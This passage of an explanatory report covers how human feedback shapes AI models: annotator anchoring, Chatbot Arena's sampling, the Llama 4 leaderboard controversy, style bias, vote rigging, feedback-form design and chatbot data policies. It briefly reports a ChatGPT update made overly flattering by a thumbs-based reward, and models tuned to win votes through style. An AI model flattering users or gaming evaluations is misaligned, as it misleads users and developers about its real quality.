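| People who thought it the smartest kind | 3 | 2 | 13 |
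| People who thought it the easiest to answer | 10 | 3 | 5 |

The result for smartness was clear, but the result for ease could be due to chance. Five of the 18 people had trouble understanding a feature question. Among the others, feature questions took an average of 4.1 seconds to answer, about as long as label questions.

Cakmak and Thomaz recommend feature questions as the main kind, which goes somewhat further than their results. They measured which questions seemed smart, not how much Simon learned from them. They also paired each kind of question with a single skill, so they judged feature questions in general by a good question about soft drinks. The argument for feature questions is still sound, because a label covers one case, while the answer to a feature question can settle many. In the paper-shape task, for example, a teacher could have said that the size of the pieces doesn't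 matter.

Another weakness of label questions is that a "no" doesn't identify the mistake. If Simon pours cereal and the person says no, the robot may have tilted the box too early, held it too high or started in the wrong place. Cakmak and Thomaz suggest that the robot should stop partway and ask whether it is right so far. A thumbs-down on a long chatbot answer doesn't identify the mistake either, and a follow-up question about the reason would help the developer narrow down the cause.

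But even a well-chosen yes/no question can lose information. One teacher approved of the way Simon poured cereal, then explained in the questionnaire that this method would work only with a full box. The teacher hadn't told Simon because they doubted it would understand anything longer than a yes.

### Showing the model's guess

Simon's teachers could test the robot to find out what it had learned. A labelling tool can make such testing unnecessary by showing the model's prediction next to each question. *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)* (Ghai, Liao and colleagues, 2020) studied how showing predictions affects the labels and the people who give them.

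The researchers recruited 36 people through Amazon's crowdworking site, Mechanical Turk. Each participant read profiles listing details such as a person's age, education and occupation, and judged whether that person earned more than $80,000 a year. The profiles and the right answers came from a US census survey. Twelve participants saw only the profile and the question. Another 12 also saw the model's prediction and said whether it was correct. The remaining 12 saw the prediction with an explanation in the form of a bar chart showing the five features that had influenced it most.

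Each participant worked with two models, in random order. The early model had learned from just two profiles and was right slightly more than half the time. The late model had learned from 200 more, which the researchers had labelled correctly in advance. Each model used uncertainty sampling to pick 20 profiles to ask about, and retrained after every answer. The researchers provided income statistics and 20 practice profiles with answers to give participants some knowledge of the subject.

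| | Question only | With prediction | With prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early model: correct labels | 66.7% | 62.1% | 63.3% |
| Early model: labels matching its prediction | 55.0% | 58.3% | 62.9% |
| Late model: correct labels | 54.2% | 58.8% | 55.0% |
| Late model: labels matching its prediction | 47.9% | 55.8% | 60.0% |

People who saw only the question didn't know the model's prediction, so their matches show how often people agree with the model without being influenced by it. The matches rise from left to right in both stages, as you would expect from anchoring, the tendency of a suggested answer to pull a person's own answer toward it.

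The study had too few participants for these averages to prove much. Comparing participants who did well on the practice profiles with those who did badly gives clearer evidence. The better-informed participants labelled more accurately with explanations than with the prediction alone. The less-informed participants became less accurate with explanations, and more likely to agree with the model when it was wrong. Ghai and colleagues call this anchoring, and they found it when they added explanations but not when they showed only the prediction. Less-informed people may find a chart of reasons convincing because they can't tell good reasons from bad ones.

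These findings need to be replicated, because splitting 12 people by practice score leaves about six in each group, and the result for wrong agreement only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. Ghai and colleagues also tested several traits against several outcomes, which makes it more likely that some of the differences arose by chance.

Explanations did help people judge the model. On a five-point scale, people who saw them gave the early model 2.42 for trust and the late model 2.99. People who saw only the question gave the early model 3.14, although it had started out little better than chance. Showing the prediction without an explanation did not bring trust into line with the model's quality. Knowing how good the model is helps anyone who has to decide when to stop labelling or whether to use the model at all.

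People who saw the explanations rated their mental workload at 3.00 with the early model and 3.14 with the late one, compared with 2.08 and 2.25 for people who saw only the question. The increase was reliable only among people who already knew something about AI, perhaps because they studied the charts more closely. People who said they don't enjoy thinking hard were less satisfied when they saw explanations.

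The charts also prompted people to comment on features, as the volunteers in Cakmak and Thomaz's study did. Some participants wrote that marital status should count for less, or asked why the model scored women lower. People who saw only the prediction wrote mainly about the person's job. Nearly half the comments on the explanations contained nothing a developer could use, but the rest in effect answered questions about features that the tool had not asked.

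None of this made a measurable difference to the models. After 20 questions, the early model was between 64% and 67% accurate in all three groups, and the late model stayed at about 80%. The late model had little left to learn from these people, because uncertainty sampling had picked profiles so difficult that participants labelled only 54% to 59% correctly, when guessing would get about half right. At that point it would have been more sensible to stop asking, or to ask someone who knew more.

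### How a guess gets back into the training data

Twenty answers may be too few for anchoring to show up in a model's accuracy. In a hypothetical longer run, a model asks about 100 examples and predicts 60 of them correctly. An annotator who can't see the predictions labels 75% correctly, both where the model is right and where it is wrong. When the predictions are shown, the annotator adopts the model's label in one in five cases where they would otherwise have disagreed.

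| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 75 | 72 |
| Labels that correct a mistake by the model | 30 | 24 |
| Labels that repeat a mistake by the model | 10 | 16 |
| Labels that agree with the model | 55 | 64 |

With the prediction hidden, the annotator disagrees with the model 45 times. The model is right in 15 of these cases and the annotator in the other 30. If the annotator sees the prediction and gives way in a fifth of each group, that corrects three labels and makes six correct ones wrong. The number of correct labels falls only from 75 to 72, which a developer could easily miss. But the labels that repeat the model's mistakes rise from 10 to 16, and all 16 go back into training as if a person had independently confirmed them.

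Worse, the annotator now agrees with the model 64 times instead of 55, so a developer who uses agreement to measure quality, as is usual, would wrongly think that the model had improved.

The change in the share of correct labels follows a simple formula:

change = s × (m − h)

Here m is the model's accuracy on the examples it asks about, h is the annotator's accuracy without help, and s is the share of disagreements in which the annotator accepts the model's guess. In the example, 0.2 × (0.60 − 0.75) is −0.03, a loss of three correct labels in every hundred. If the model were right 80% of the time, there would be a gain of one in every hundred. But the annotator would still correct fewer of the model's mistakes (12 instead of 15), and the model learns most from those corrections.

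The formula assumes that people defer to wrong predictions as readily as to right ones. If they defer mostly when they are wrong themselves, showing them the prediction improves the labels even when the model is less accurate than they are. The better-informed people in Ghai and colleagues' study may have used the explanations this way, while the less-informed, who needed more help, seem to have done the reverse.

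### Whether annotators should always see a prediction

In *Understanding How Humans Inject Knowledge into Machine Learning Workflows through Visual Analytics*, Xing, Beaucamp and colleagues (July 2026) recommend that tools always show the model's current prediction during labelling, ideally with its confidence. Their survey covers 184 papers on interactive charts and displays for machine learning. Of the 36 systems in which people worked on labels, 22 displayed neither the model's predictions nor the correct labels. Xing and colleagues argue that predictions would help annotators concentrate on cases where they disagree with the model or where the model is unsure.

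The survey counted what existing tools do, so it can show that most of them hide the model's prediction, but not that people label better when they see it. Xing and colleagues list as an open research question how to balance showing predictions, which may bias annotators, against hiding them, which may waste effort on easy examples. It's odd to recommend always showing predictions while that question is open.

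Some evidence supports showing people the model's guess. Ghai and colleagues cite an earlier study by Rosenthal and Dey in which people labelled more accurately when they had extra context and could see the system's prediction. But those people were filling in a questionnaire, not training a live model. Unlike Ghai and colleagues' participants, they did not face questions that got harder as a model learned.

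Xing and colleagues' survey also recommends that labelling tools use active learning by default, for example with uncertainty sampling, which makes the first recommendation riskier. The model's predictions are least likely to be right on the examples this picks, so m in the formula is low. A tool that followed both recommendations would therefore show predictions exactly when annotators should give them the least weight. Showing the model's confidence as well would help if annotators take it into account and it is a good guide to the model's accuracy.

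Some newer tools try to direct people's attention to the guesses the model is unsure about. The image-labelling interface in *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026) puts a red border around a box when the model is unsure of its position and a blue one when it is sure. Annotators are asked to check every box but look hardest at the red ones. This should help them catch errors where the model is unsure. But confident errors get a blue border, and annotators in a hurry may pass over them faster than they would without the colours.

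Another approach is to choose some labels for review at random. *Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review* (2026) describes a system for labelling cells in microscope images. An expert checks a random sample from each batch, and the software uses the corrections to decide which of the remaining cells it can label automatically. Random checks can also catch mistakes the model made with high confidence. But the expert sees the model's label while checking it, so anchoring could still distort the result. If the model is wrong about 10% of the cells and the expert misses one mistake in five, the measured error rate will be 8%, and the software may label more cells automatically than it should.

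The suggested answer can also come from a language model. The tool in *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026), which people use to assess AI-generated images, can fill in answers with a language model before the annotator starts, and it marks them as AI suggestions. The marking may do little to stop annotators from accepting wrong answers. Ghai and colleagues' participants also knew that the predictions came from a model, and the less-informed among them still made errors by following them. Annotators may be even more likely to accept an answer that is already filled in, because accepting it takes no work.

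We don't yet know how far such suggestions shift people's labels. A capable language model may well be more accurate than a tired annotator, in which case the formula predicts better labels overall. The greatest danger comes when a developer uses these labels to test the model that made the suggestions, or a similar one. If annotators partly copied the suggestions, the tested model will get credit for some of its own mistakes.

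On this evidence, always showing the model's predictions is the wrong rule. Showing them makes sense when the annotators know the subject, when the model is more accurate than they are on the examples in question, or when the aim is to help people decide whether the model is good enough to use. It makes less sense when novices are labelling the examples that the model finds hardest, and the least sense when the labels are for a test set. A designer who wants the benefits of both approaches could ask for the label first, then reveal the prediction and let the annotator reconsider, keeping both answers. The first answer would be free of anchoring, and comparing the two would show how much the prediction influences annotators. This would add a step to every label.

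People who rate chatbots can't work in that order, because they have to read an answer before they can judge it. They often ask about things they don't know well, so they are in much the same position as the people who scored badly on the practice profiles. A chatbot's answer also tends to come with its own explanation.

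## Chatbot Arena: choosing which answers users compare

Chatbot Arena is a free public website that ranks language models by visitors' votes and hides the models' names until each vote is cast. Researchers, most of them at the University of California, Berkeley, opened it in April 2023. It later became a company, LMArena, which shortened its name to Arena in early 2026. Developers often promote their models by citing their rankings on the site. By 2026, Arena claimed more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes.

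### What voters see

A visitor types any question or request, and two models answer side by side. The visitor can pick the better answer, call a tie, mark both as bad, or keep chatting with both models before deciding. After the vote, the site reveals the models' names. In *Chatbot Arena* (2024), Chiang, Zheng and colleagues asked for comparisons instead of scores, as Christiano and colleagues had, because different people grade by different standards.

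Hiding model names stops people from voting for the brand they expect to be better and makes it harder for a company's fans or staff to favour its models. A model may still name itself in an answer, so the site throws out conversations that mention a model or its maker. Visitors can also chat with models they choose by name, but Arena left votes from those chats out of the ranking because the voters knew which models they were judging.

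In March 2026, Arena began turning a tenth of its one-model chats into comparisons between two randomly chosen models, and in May it began counting the votes. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists two new biases in these votes. People favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat. Hiding the models' names may not prevent the second bias, since a model from the same company may write in a way that fits the conversation so far.

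Chiang and colleagues checked the quality of the votes by asking graduate students to judge a sample of the same comparisons. The students did not know which models they were judging, and they spent three to five minutes on each comparison, including checking facts. Voters agreed with individual students 73% to 83% of the time, while pairs of students agreed with each other 79% to 90% of the time. Chiang and colleagues attributed most of the gap to voters who made mistakes or missed factual errors. Voters still ranked the models in the right order, preferring GPT-4-Turbo to the much weaker Llama-2-13b in 81% of cases, compared with 87% and 89% for the two students. Comparing two strong models that differ mainly in subtle errors would be a harder test.

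### Which two models to show

The visitor chooses the question and the site chooses the models. With 50 models there are 1,225 possible pairs, and showing them equally often would spend many votes on pairs whose result is already clear. Chiang and colleagues instead gave each pair a weight:

weight = √(V / n) − √(V / (n + 1))

Here n is the number of votes the pair has received, and V is the estimated variance of its result, which measures how much the votes fluctuate. The first term is the standard error, the typical size of the error in the estimated result, so the weight is how much one more vote would shrink that error. The site then picked pairs at random, with probabilities proportional to their weights.

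If two pairs both have V = 1, a pair with 10 votes has a weight of 0.3162 − 0.3015, or about 0.0147, and a pair with 100 votes has a weight of 0.1000 − 0.0995, or about 0.0005. Calculated from the unrounded weights, the site would show the first pair about 30 times as often as the second.

Evenly matched models also get more votes, because their results are less certain. The variance of a single vote is 0.25 if voters split 50–50 and 0.09 if they split 90–10. If both pairs have the same number of votes, the even pair gets about 1.7 times the weight. This resembles uncertainty sampling, except that the aim is an accurate ranking and the question plays no part in the rule.

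The ranking calculation divides each vote by the probability of showing that pair, so that frequently shown pairs don't dominate the ranking. A vote on a pair with a 1% chance of appearing counts ten times as much as a vote on a pair with a 10% chance.

Chiang and colleagues tested the rule on simulated votes, using model strengths estimated from 213,576 real ones:

| | Votes needed with the rule | Votes needed with random pairs | Extra votes for random pairs |
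|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate of each pair, to a precision of 0.2 | 4,400 | 6,800 | 54% |
| Score of each model, to a precision of 0.3 | 16,400 | 17,200 | 5% |

The public ranking uses the scores, so the smaller saving is the relevant one. Scores probably benefit less because the Bradley-Terry formula already uses each vote on one pair to help estimate other models' scores.

The site no longer describes its sampling this way. In 2025, LMArena said it showed the newest and best models more often, to rate new models quickly and give visitors a good experience. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a policy dated 30 April, gives public models a "typically uniform" chance of appearing, with adjustments such as extra appearances for new or leading models. The current version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps the uniform default but omits those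 examples. Favouring new models has much the same effect as the 2024 rule, because new models have few votes. Favouring the leaders mainly serves visitors, who come partly to use the best models for free. If the old rule saved only about 5% of votes, the site lost little precision by dropping it.

Precise scores require many votes under any rule for choosing pairs. In the ranking for 16–22 November 2026, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 published in *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), the leading model had a score of 1527 ± 10 after 4,262 votes. An older model in eighth place had 1503 ± 3 after 84,188. The scores follow the Elo scale used in chess, on which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons. The leading model's 24-point lead over the older one means winning about 53%, and the models in seventh to tenth place were only two points apart.

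Researchers still use the site's data to study which comparisons people should label. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) tests selection rules on 49,635 archived comparisons, combining at most a few hundred human votes with up to 1,024 judgements by AI models. The proposed rule did best on average, but its advantage shrank as the number of AI judgements grew.

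### How votes reach the models

Arena votes influence models indirectly, through developers who use the scores to choose between versions and can train on the conversations. Arena tests unreleased versions under code names, gives the developer the results privately and shares conversation data to help improve the model. It also sells evaluations. In a funding announcement, LMArena (2026) named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies that use its evaluations to improve their models.

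Meta's release of Llama 4 in April 2025 made this influence visible. Its Maverick model went straight to second place, but people who used the public version did not find it that good. Meta had entered a different version, "optimized for conversationality", according to the press article *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), the site said Meta should have made clear that this model was customised for human preference. The site released more than 2,000 of the comparisons, changed its policy and added the public version. The Decoder reported in *Popular AI benchmark LMArena allegedly favors large providers, study claims* that the public version did much worse.

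Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, argued that the problem went well beyond one model. They analysed two million comparisons involving 243 models from 42 developers. Several of them work for Cohere, a developer that competes in the ranking, and they disclose this. They found that:

- Meta tested 27 private versions in the run-up to Llama 4, or 43 if the site's separate ranking for image understanding is included. Google tested ten between January and March 2025.
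- Google's models received an estimated 19.2% of the data and OpenAI's 20.4%. All 83 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, received 29.7% between them.
- Individual models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while the maximum for Reka, a small developer, was 3.3%.
- The site had quietly stopped showing 205 models, though it listed only 47 as retired.

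Singh and colleagues called for a return to the 2024 sampling rule, which the site did not appear to be following. LMArena's statement that it favoured the best models is stronger evidence of this than the daily maximums, which are inconclusive because a new model with few votes would also appear often under the rule.

Singh and colleagues' main complaint was that a developer could test many versions and publish only the best score. In one test, they entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069 with margins of about 20 points. Four other models ranked between the copies. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097. They also simulated the gain from testing more versions, but their figures are inconsistent. A summary of the findings gives about 100 points for ten versions, while the main text gives about 50 points for 20.

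If all the versions were equally good and each score had a margin of ±20 points, the highest-scoring of ten would score about 16 points too high on average by luck alone, and the highest-scoring of 27 about 20. A gain of 50 or 100 points would require voters to prefer some versions to others.

LMArena argued in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the selection bias "vanishes rapidly" as new votes come in. New votes do remove the effect of luck. But if a version won because Arena's voters prefer its style, new votes will confirm its lead, and the developer will have released the version best suited to those voters. Chiang and colleagues expected these voters to be mostly hobbyists and researchers. The voters' questions are also unusual. Singh and colleagues cite a count of 33,000 conversations, of which dozens were about *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer.

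Singh and colleagues also measured the effect of training on the site's data. They trained three copies of a seven-billion-parameter model with different shares of Arena data, then compared each with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 500 difficult questions from the site. An AI judge picked the winners. The last column gives accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Share of training data from Arena | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU |
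|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Arena data more than doubled the win rate without improving the MMLU score. Singh and colleagues see a risk that developers will fit their models to the site instead of improving them in general. That risk is real, but a model that has learned to answer real people's questions may have become more useful in ways a multiple-choice test can't measure. The AI judge may also have rewarded the same style that voters like.

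The site accepted some of the criticism. It promised to state that every developer may test several versions, and to mark which models it has retired. Since September 2025, it has labelled the score of a model tested before release as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. But it disputed other claims, including, as The Decoder reported, that entering several versions automatically gives an advantage. It also stressed that it publishes a score only for the model the developer releases. Willison found this disappointing, because developers could still try dozens of versions without disclosing the other scores. The current policy still allows this, because it sets no fixed limit on the number of private versions (Singh and colleagues had suggested three at a time) and does not require the site to publish the private versions' scores.

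### Length, formatting and the correction for style

Voters may prefer an answer because it is longer or better laid out, even if it is no more accurate. Surge AI, a company that sells human-labelled data, reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. It argues that voters reward confident, heavily formatted answers over correct ones. Its example is the tuned Maverick answering a question about the time with bullet points, bold text and emojis. Surge AI has a commercial interest in discrediting free votes, and its 52% depends on its own judgement of the answers. The graduate students in the 2024 check disagreed with voters much less often. But the check also showed that voters missed factual errors, so a well-presented wrong answer can win.

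Arena's correction for style adds a term to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B + γz))

Here s_A and s_B are the models' scores, z is the difference in style between the two answers, and γ is the effect of that difference on voters. Style includes length and the amount of formatting, such as headings, lists and bold text. The calculation estimates γ and the scores together, which is possible because the same model's answers vary in length.

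Suppose two models are equally good, but voters choose the longer answer 60% of the time. If model A writes the longer answer in 90% of comparisons, it wins 58% of them (0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 40%). The ordinary formula gives A a lead of about 56 points. The corrected formula attributes the whole lead to length and scores the models equally.

The correction can also go too far. Some longer answers win because they explain something the shorter ones leave out, and the formula doesn't distinguish useful length from padding. Style also affects votes differently in different tasks, which is why the site went back to the ordinary formula in August 2025 for its ranking of models that search the web. The correction covers only the features someone has thought to measure. LMArena later introduced another correction for emotional tone, after noticing that newer models seemed more expressive.

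The correction changes the ranking but not the votes. If voters chose long, heavily formatted answers, a developer who trains on their votes will still teach the model to write that way. To prevent this, the developer would have to make a similar correction when training the reward model.

Arena has also begun to measure things other than preference. In 2026, it added a factuality score based on checking the claims in models' answers, according to Mehr News' *رتبه بندی مدلهای هوش مصنوعی*, an Iranian report on the rankings. Since June 2026, it has ranked agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) partly by implicit feedback, such as whether users download the files or ask for another try.

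These measures can also reward the wrong thing. One agent score measured how often a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it. A model that made more mistakes had more chances to score, while a model that got the task right the first time earned nothing. In September 2026, Arena changed the calculation to count every answer it could judge.

### False votes

Anyone can vote, including people who want to vote dishonestly. *LMArena (Chatbot Arena)*, a secondary source from systems-analysis.ru, reports, based on studies from 2025, that hundreds to thousands of votes are needed to shift the ranking. That is a small fraction of the site's total, but a new model's score depends on only a few thousand votes.

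Suppose a model has won 55% of its comparisons against average opponents, and someone adds 300 false wins. If the model had 4,262 votes, like the leader in November 2026, its score would rise by about 21 points, twice its margin of error. With 84,188 votes, its score would rise by about one point. The "preliminary" label marks some of the scores that are easiest to distort.

Defences against vote rigging reduce its effect but don't eliminate it. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025), blocking users who repeatedly submitted the same vote cut the rank gain from one kind of attack by 80%. A filter based on the models' usual win rates worked less well against the strongest attacks, which still raised a model by more than six places.

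Chiang and colleagues had tried to detect suspicious voters by comparing each person's votes with earlier votes on the same pairs. They tested this on 25 ordinary users and 25 bad users, whose messages were repetitive or meaningless, such as "hi" sent 100 times. At the stricter of two settings, the method flagged one ordinary user and 13 bad users. It missed nearly half the bad users, even though they weren't trying to avoid detection. Chiang and colleagues report a true positive rate of about 90%, but that figure is the share of flagged users who were bad.

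The site added a filter for statistically unusual voters in September 2025, and systems-analysis.ru also lists logins and checks for automated visitors among the site's protections. These measures make attacks harder. But a filter for unusual voters may also exclude honest people with unusual tastes, and it can't detect a bias that most voters share.

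## Feedback buttons and training notices in consumer AI products

Arena's visitors know they are there to judge answers, but users of most other AI products rate an answer only if they notice a button, understand its purpose and think it worth pressing. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) examined how products ask for feedback and tested a form of their own. The study was a collaboration between researchers in Berkeley and the shopping site eBay, whose uses of AI include writing item descriptions and helping shoppers.

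### How products ask

In early 2025, Frik and colleagues inspected the free English-language versions of 40 mostly popular products with generative AI features. Eight had no feedback form for the AI. The other 32 were ten general AI tools (such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini), five shopping features, 11 features in other websites and apps, and six from eBay. The team compared these 32 on 16 dimensions, including where the feedback request appeared, which questions were asked, which ready-made answers were offered and whether users could withdraw their feedback.

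Next, 24 eBay employees rated 12 products: four general AI tools, four shopping features from other companies and four eBay features. The raters included designers, engineers, lawyers and privacy specialists. Each person rated three products, so each product had about six raters. They scored each product on 11 criteria, such as how easy the form was to find and how clear its wording was, using a four-point scale from "very poorly" to "very well". The AI tools and the shopping features received a similar range of ratings, and neither group did better overall. The paper gives no scores for individual products, so the useful findings are in the raters' comments.

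The most common faults were basic. Some products hid the button until the user hovered over the answer or, on a phone, pressed and held it. Others put the button in a menu where people would expect to find settings. Some phone versions asked different questions from the web version of the same product, or did not accept feedback at all.

People who found the form then had to work out what the options meant. The listed reasons included "text rendering", "overactive refusal" and "being lazy", and the eBay staff found it hard to tell "irrelevant" from "inaccurate". When a feature produced both a written answer and a set of recommended items, people also disagreed about whether the thumbs below referred to the items, everything on the screen or the feature in general. Their votes would look identical in the log, so a developer might train the model to write differently when people had actually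 disliked the items.

Few forms gave people a reason to provide feedback. A line such as "your feedback will help improve the model" describes a benefit to the company but no specific benefit to the user. After a user submitted a rating, some products showed only a tick that faded away.

Nearly every product asked what was wrong with a bad answer, but far fewer asked in the same detail what was right with a good one. Ethayarajh and colleagues' weights can correct for a shortage of upvotes, but they can't supply reasons that users were never asked for. Complaints about bias or harm were harder to make, because some lists left them out and others put them one level down or behind a separate "Report" option. A low count of such complaints might only mean that users didn't find where to make them.

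### A better form

Frik and colleagues used these findings to build a clickable prototype, then watched 13 American eBay users try it in one-hour video interviews. Each person imagined a problem with an eBay feature, such as an offensive or inaccurate answer, and showed how they would report it. The prototype had thumbs, a list of eight reasons, a text box and a thank-you message with a link to unsend the feedback. These are the main recommendations that came out of the whole study:

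| Recommendation | Reason |
|---|---|
| Use high-contrast thumbs as the main way to start | Five stars demanded more precision than people wanted to give, and a text link was easier to miss |
| Put the thumbs directly below the answer, always visible | Everyone noticed them there, while menus and hovering hide them |
| Add a bold label, such as "Share feedback on image" | People notice the thumbs sooner and know what to judge |
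| Offer a separate "Report a problem" option | Some people with a serious or technical problem took the thumbs for a simple vote and looked elsewhere |
| List six to eight reasons, allow several choices and end with "Other" | Choosing is quicker than typing, the company can sort the answers, and "Other" shows that different complaints are welcome |
| Provide a fairly large text box for any comment | A small box suggests that the company wants a short answer, and some people thought the box was only for problems missing from the list |
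| Make everything after the thumb optional | People who think they must explain may leave without sending even the vote |
| Explain how users will benefit, and thank them | "Model improvement" has no clear connection to what the user wants |
| Fill in the chosen thumb, then disable it | People want confirmation, and clicking a second time confused them |
| Give people 5 to 10 seconds to unsend | Some people press the wrong button or write in anger |
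| Put a short privacy note beside the send button, with a link to a page about feedback | People need the information when they decide, and general privacy policies rarely explain what happens to feedback |
| Use the same form on phones and computers | Differences confuse people, and some phone versions left out privacy information |
| Leave out screenshots unless the team needs them | Most people doubted that they would bother |

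Several of the prototype's reasons confused people. Some could not see how "Stereotyping or bias" applied to a shopping site, and those who chose it also ticked "Offensive or inappropriate". People took "unsafe" to mean physical danger, not harassment. They also doubted they could recognise a breach of copyright or privacy law. Frik and colleagues therefore suggest broader choices, such as "Offensive or biased" and "Potential legal, copyright, or privacy issue". The word "potential" makes clear that users are not expected to have legal expertise.

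Broader categories are easier to choose between, but they give the developer less information. If one checkbox covers both swearing and unfair treatment of groups of people, a company can't count how many complaints are about its model being unfair. It would have to read users' comments, and most people may not write any. Most people who saw a list tailored to one feature found it more relevant, but a company can compare its features more easily if they all use the same list.

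Button names can also change what people judge. Frik and colleagues warn against calling the thumbs "Like" or "Helpful", because people might then consider looks or usefulness and ignore problems such as bias. A reward model trained on those votes would learn to predict a narrower judgment than the developer wanted.

Frik and colleagues advise companies to move frequently chosen reasons to the top of the list and perhaps drop or reword the rare ones, except those about bias and harm. Reordering the list could distort the feedback, because if people tend to choose from the top, a reason that starts slightly ahead will be chosen more often due to its position and look even more important. A company could check for this by showing a small share of users the list in random order.

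The advice to make details optional is also a compromise. One participant thought the word "optional" made it too easy to skip them, and a few suggested requiring at least one reason. Frik and colleagues answer that a vote without details is better than no vote. That is true for a company that wants to spot a sudden rise in complaints, but less clear for training, because a thumbs-down without a reason could have many causes. Thumbs votes do affect models. OpenAI named a reward signal based partly on them as one cause of an overly flattering ChatGPT update in 2025. A developer could keep the details optional and still treat explained and unexplained votes differently in training.

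After trying the prototype, the eBay users said that a form designed for AI features made them more confident that the company would listen. That is trust in the company, whereas Honeycutt and colleagues found that corrections lower trust in a program's accuracy. A good form could therefore raise users' trust in the company while lowering their trust in the program's accuracy.

The evidence is stronger for the faults than for the remedies. One clear case is enough to show that a company has hidden a button or used an obscure term. Choosing between two designs requires more than the study's 13 participants, who were all eBay users aged 36 to 70. About five of them used eBay's AI features less than once a year. The researchers also revised some screens between interviews, so not everyone judged the same version. No participant had a real problem to report, and the study did not measure whether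 the form would bring in more feedback or better labels.

The raters all worked for eBay and were partly judging their own company's products. eBay also funded the Berkeley researchers and edited the manuscript to protect confidential information, though the researchers led the study and ran and analysed the interviews themselves. eBay plans to base a new feedback template on the prototype. It could then run an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to different versions and compares the results.

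### A question without a stated purpose

Most of the products that Frik and colleagues reviewed gave no indication of what would happen to people's feedback. Users then have to guess, as they did when YouTube began asking some viewers on 17 March 2026 whether a video felt like "AI slop", meaning low-quality material made with AI. The answer options ranged from "not at all" to "extremely".

The Daily Dot's *YouTube’s new prompt asking “does this feel like AI slop?” raises questions* describes reactions on the social network X. Several people claimed that Google, YouTube's owner, would use the answers to train its own AI to make slop that viewers couldn't recognise. One complained that YouTube was turning two billion users into unpaid trainers.

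The article gives no evidence for this and quotes no explanation of the question from YouTube. In his January letter, YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, had named low-quality AI content as a priority for 2026 and said the company would build on its systems against spam and clickbait. A question about slop would fit that plan. But he also promised users more tools for making videos with AI, so the letter did little to reassure anyone who was already suspicious.

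The suspicion is at least technically plausible. A model trained on the answers could predict which videos viewers will call slop, and YouTube could use it to recommend those videos less often. A developer could also use the same model as a reward model that marks down a video generator for output that scores as slop. To settle the matter, YouTube would have to explain what it does with the answers and rule out using them to train a video generator. The Daily Dot mentions that people are wary because Google, which owns YouTube, also owns reCAPTCHA, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, and people's answers to those puzzles turned out to be used to train AI.

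Another problem is that the question combines two judgements. A viewer may think a video is obviously AI-made but very good, or human-made but bad, and neither opinion has a clear place on the scale. Suspicion could also make the answers less reliable. Viewers who believe they are helping to disguise slop have a reason to answer falsely or close the window, and those who do answer may be the people who worry least about AI content.

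### What a rating sends to the company

Many of the eBay users expected a thumbs-down to include the answer and the exchange that led to it. Only two thought of other data, such as their location or purchase history. One was unhappy that a record of the session would also be sent, because it was unclear how far back the record went. The record sent with feedback on the best-known chatbots can go back a long way.

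ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all have training turned on by default for adults with personal accounts. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* explains that ChatGPT trains on conversations unless users opt out. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes training on Claude chats as something users choose to allow, but Tom's Guide's *Your Claude chats are being used to train AI* reports that the option is already enabled when new users sign up. Gemini's Keep Activity setting controls both training and saved chat history, and Google turns it on by default for users aged 18 or over.

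The table compares the three companies' rules for personal accounts, as their help pages gave them in 2026:

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training at the start | On | On, with a choice at sign-up | On for adults |
| How to refuse | Turn off "Improve the model for everyone" in Data controls | Turn off "Help improve Claude" in Privacy Settings | Turn off Keep Activity in the Activity menu |
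| What a rating can still send after refusal | The entire conversation | The entire conversation | The last 24 hours of chats, including uploaded files |
| Can the company train on it? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Gemini users lose the most by opting out of training. Turning off Keep Activity also disconnects Gmail, Google Maps, Spotify and other services, and new chats no longer appear in the user's history. Some people may leave it on only to let Gemini read their email, which makes the setting a poor guide to what they think about training. ChatGPT and Claude have a separate switch for training, so their users don't face that choice.

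Opting out of training mainly affects future conversations. OpenAI promises not to train on new ones. Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* says the company will also stop using chats it has already stored, but they remain in models that it has already trained or started training. Anthropic can still use conversations flagged for safety review, for example to train models for its safeguards team. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* says the settings don't stop the company from turning chats into anonymised data to improve its services.

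In all three products, pressing thumbs-up or thumbs-down creates an exception to the user's opt-out from training. According to OpenAI's *Data Controls FAQ*, the company may train on the whole conversation even if the user had opted out. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) reports that Anthropic may also process content that users send as feedback after opting out. Google collects the last 24 hours of chats to help it understand the feedback. Someone who asks Gemini about a medical test in the morning and gives a recipe a thumbs-down in the evening could therefore send Google both conversations.

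A rating can also let the company keep a chat for much longer. If a user refuses training, Anthropic normally keeps their chats for 30 days, but it can keep a rated conversation for up to five years. When Keep Activity is off, Google normally keeps Gemini chats for 72 hours, but it can keep reviewed feedback and the related conversations for up to three years. Anthropic removes the link to the user's ID before it uses the feedback, and Google stores reviewed feedback separately from the account. Neither step removes a name the user typed into the chat, although Anthropic says it also filters or obscures sensitive data.

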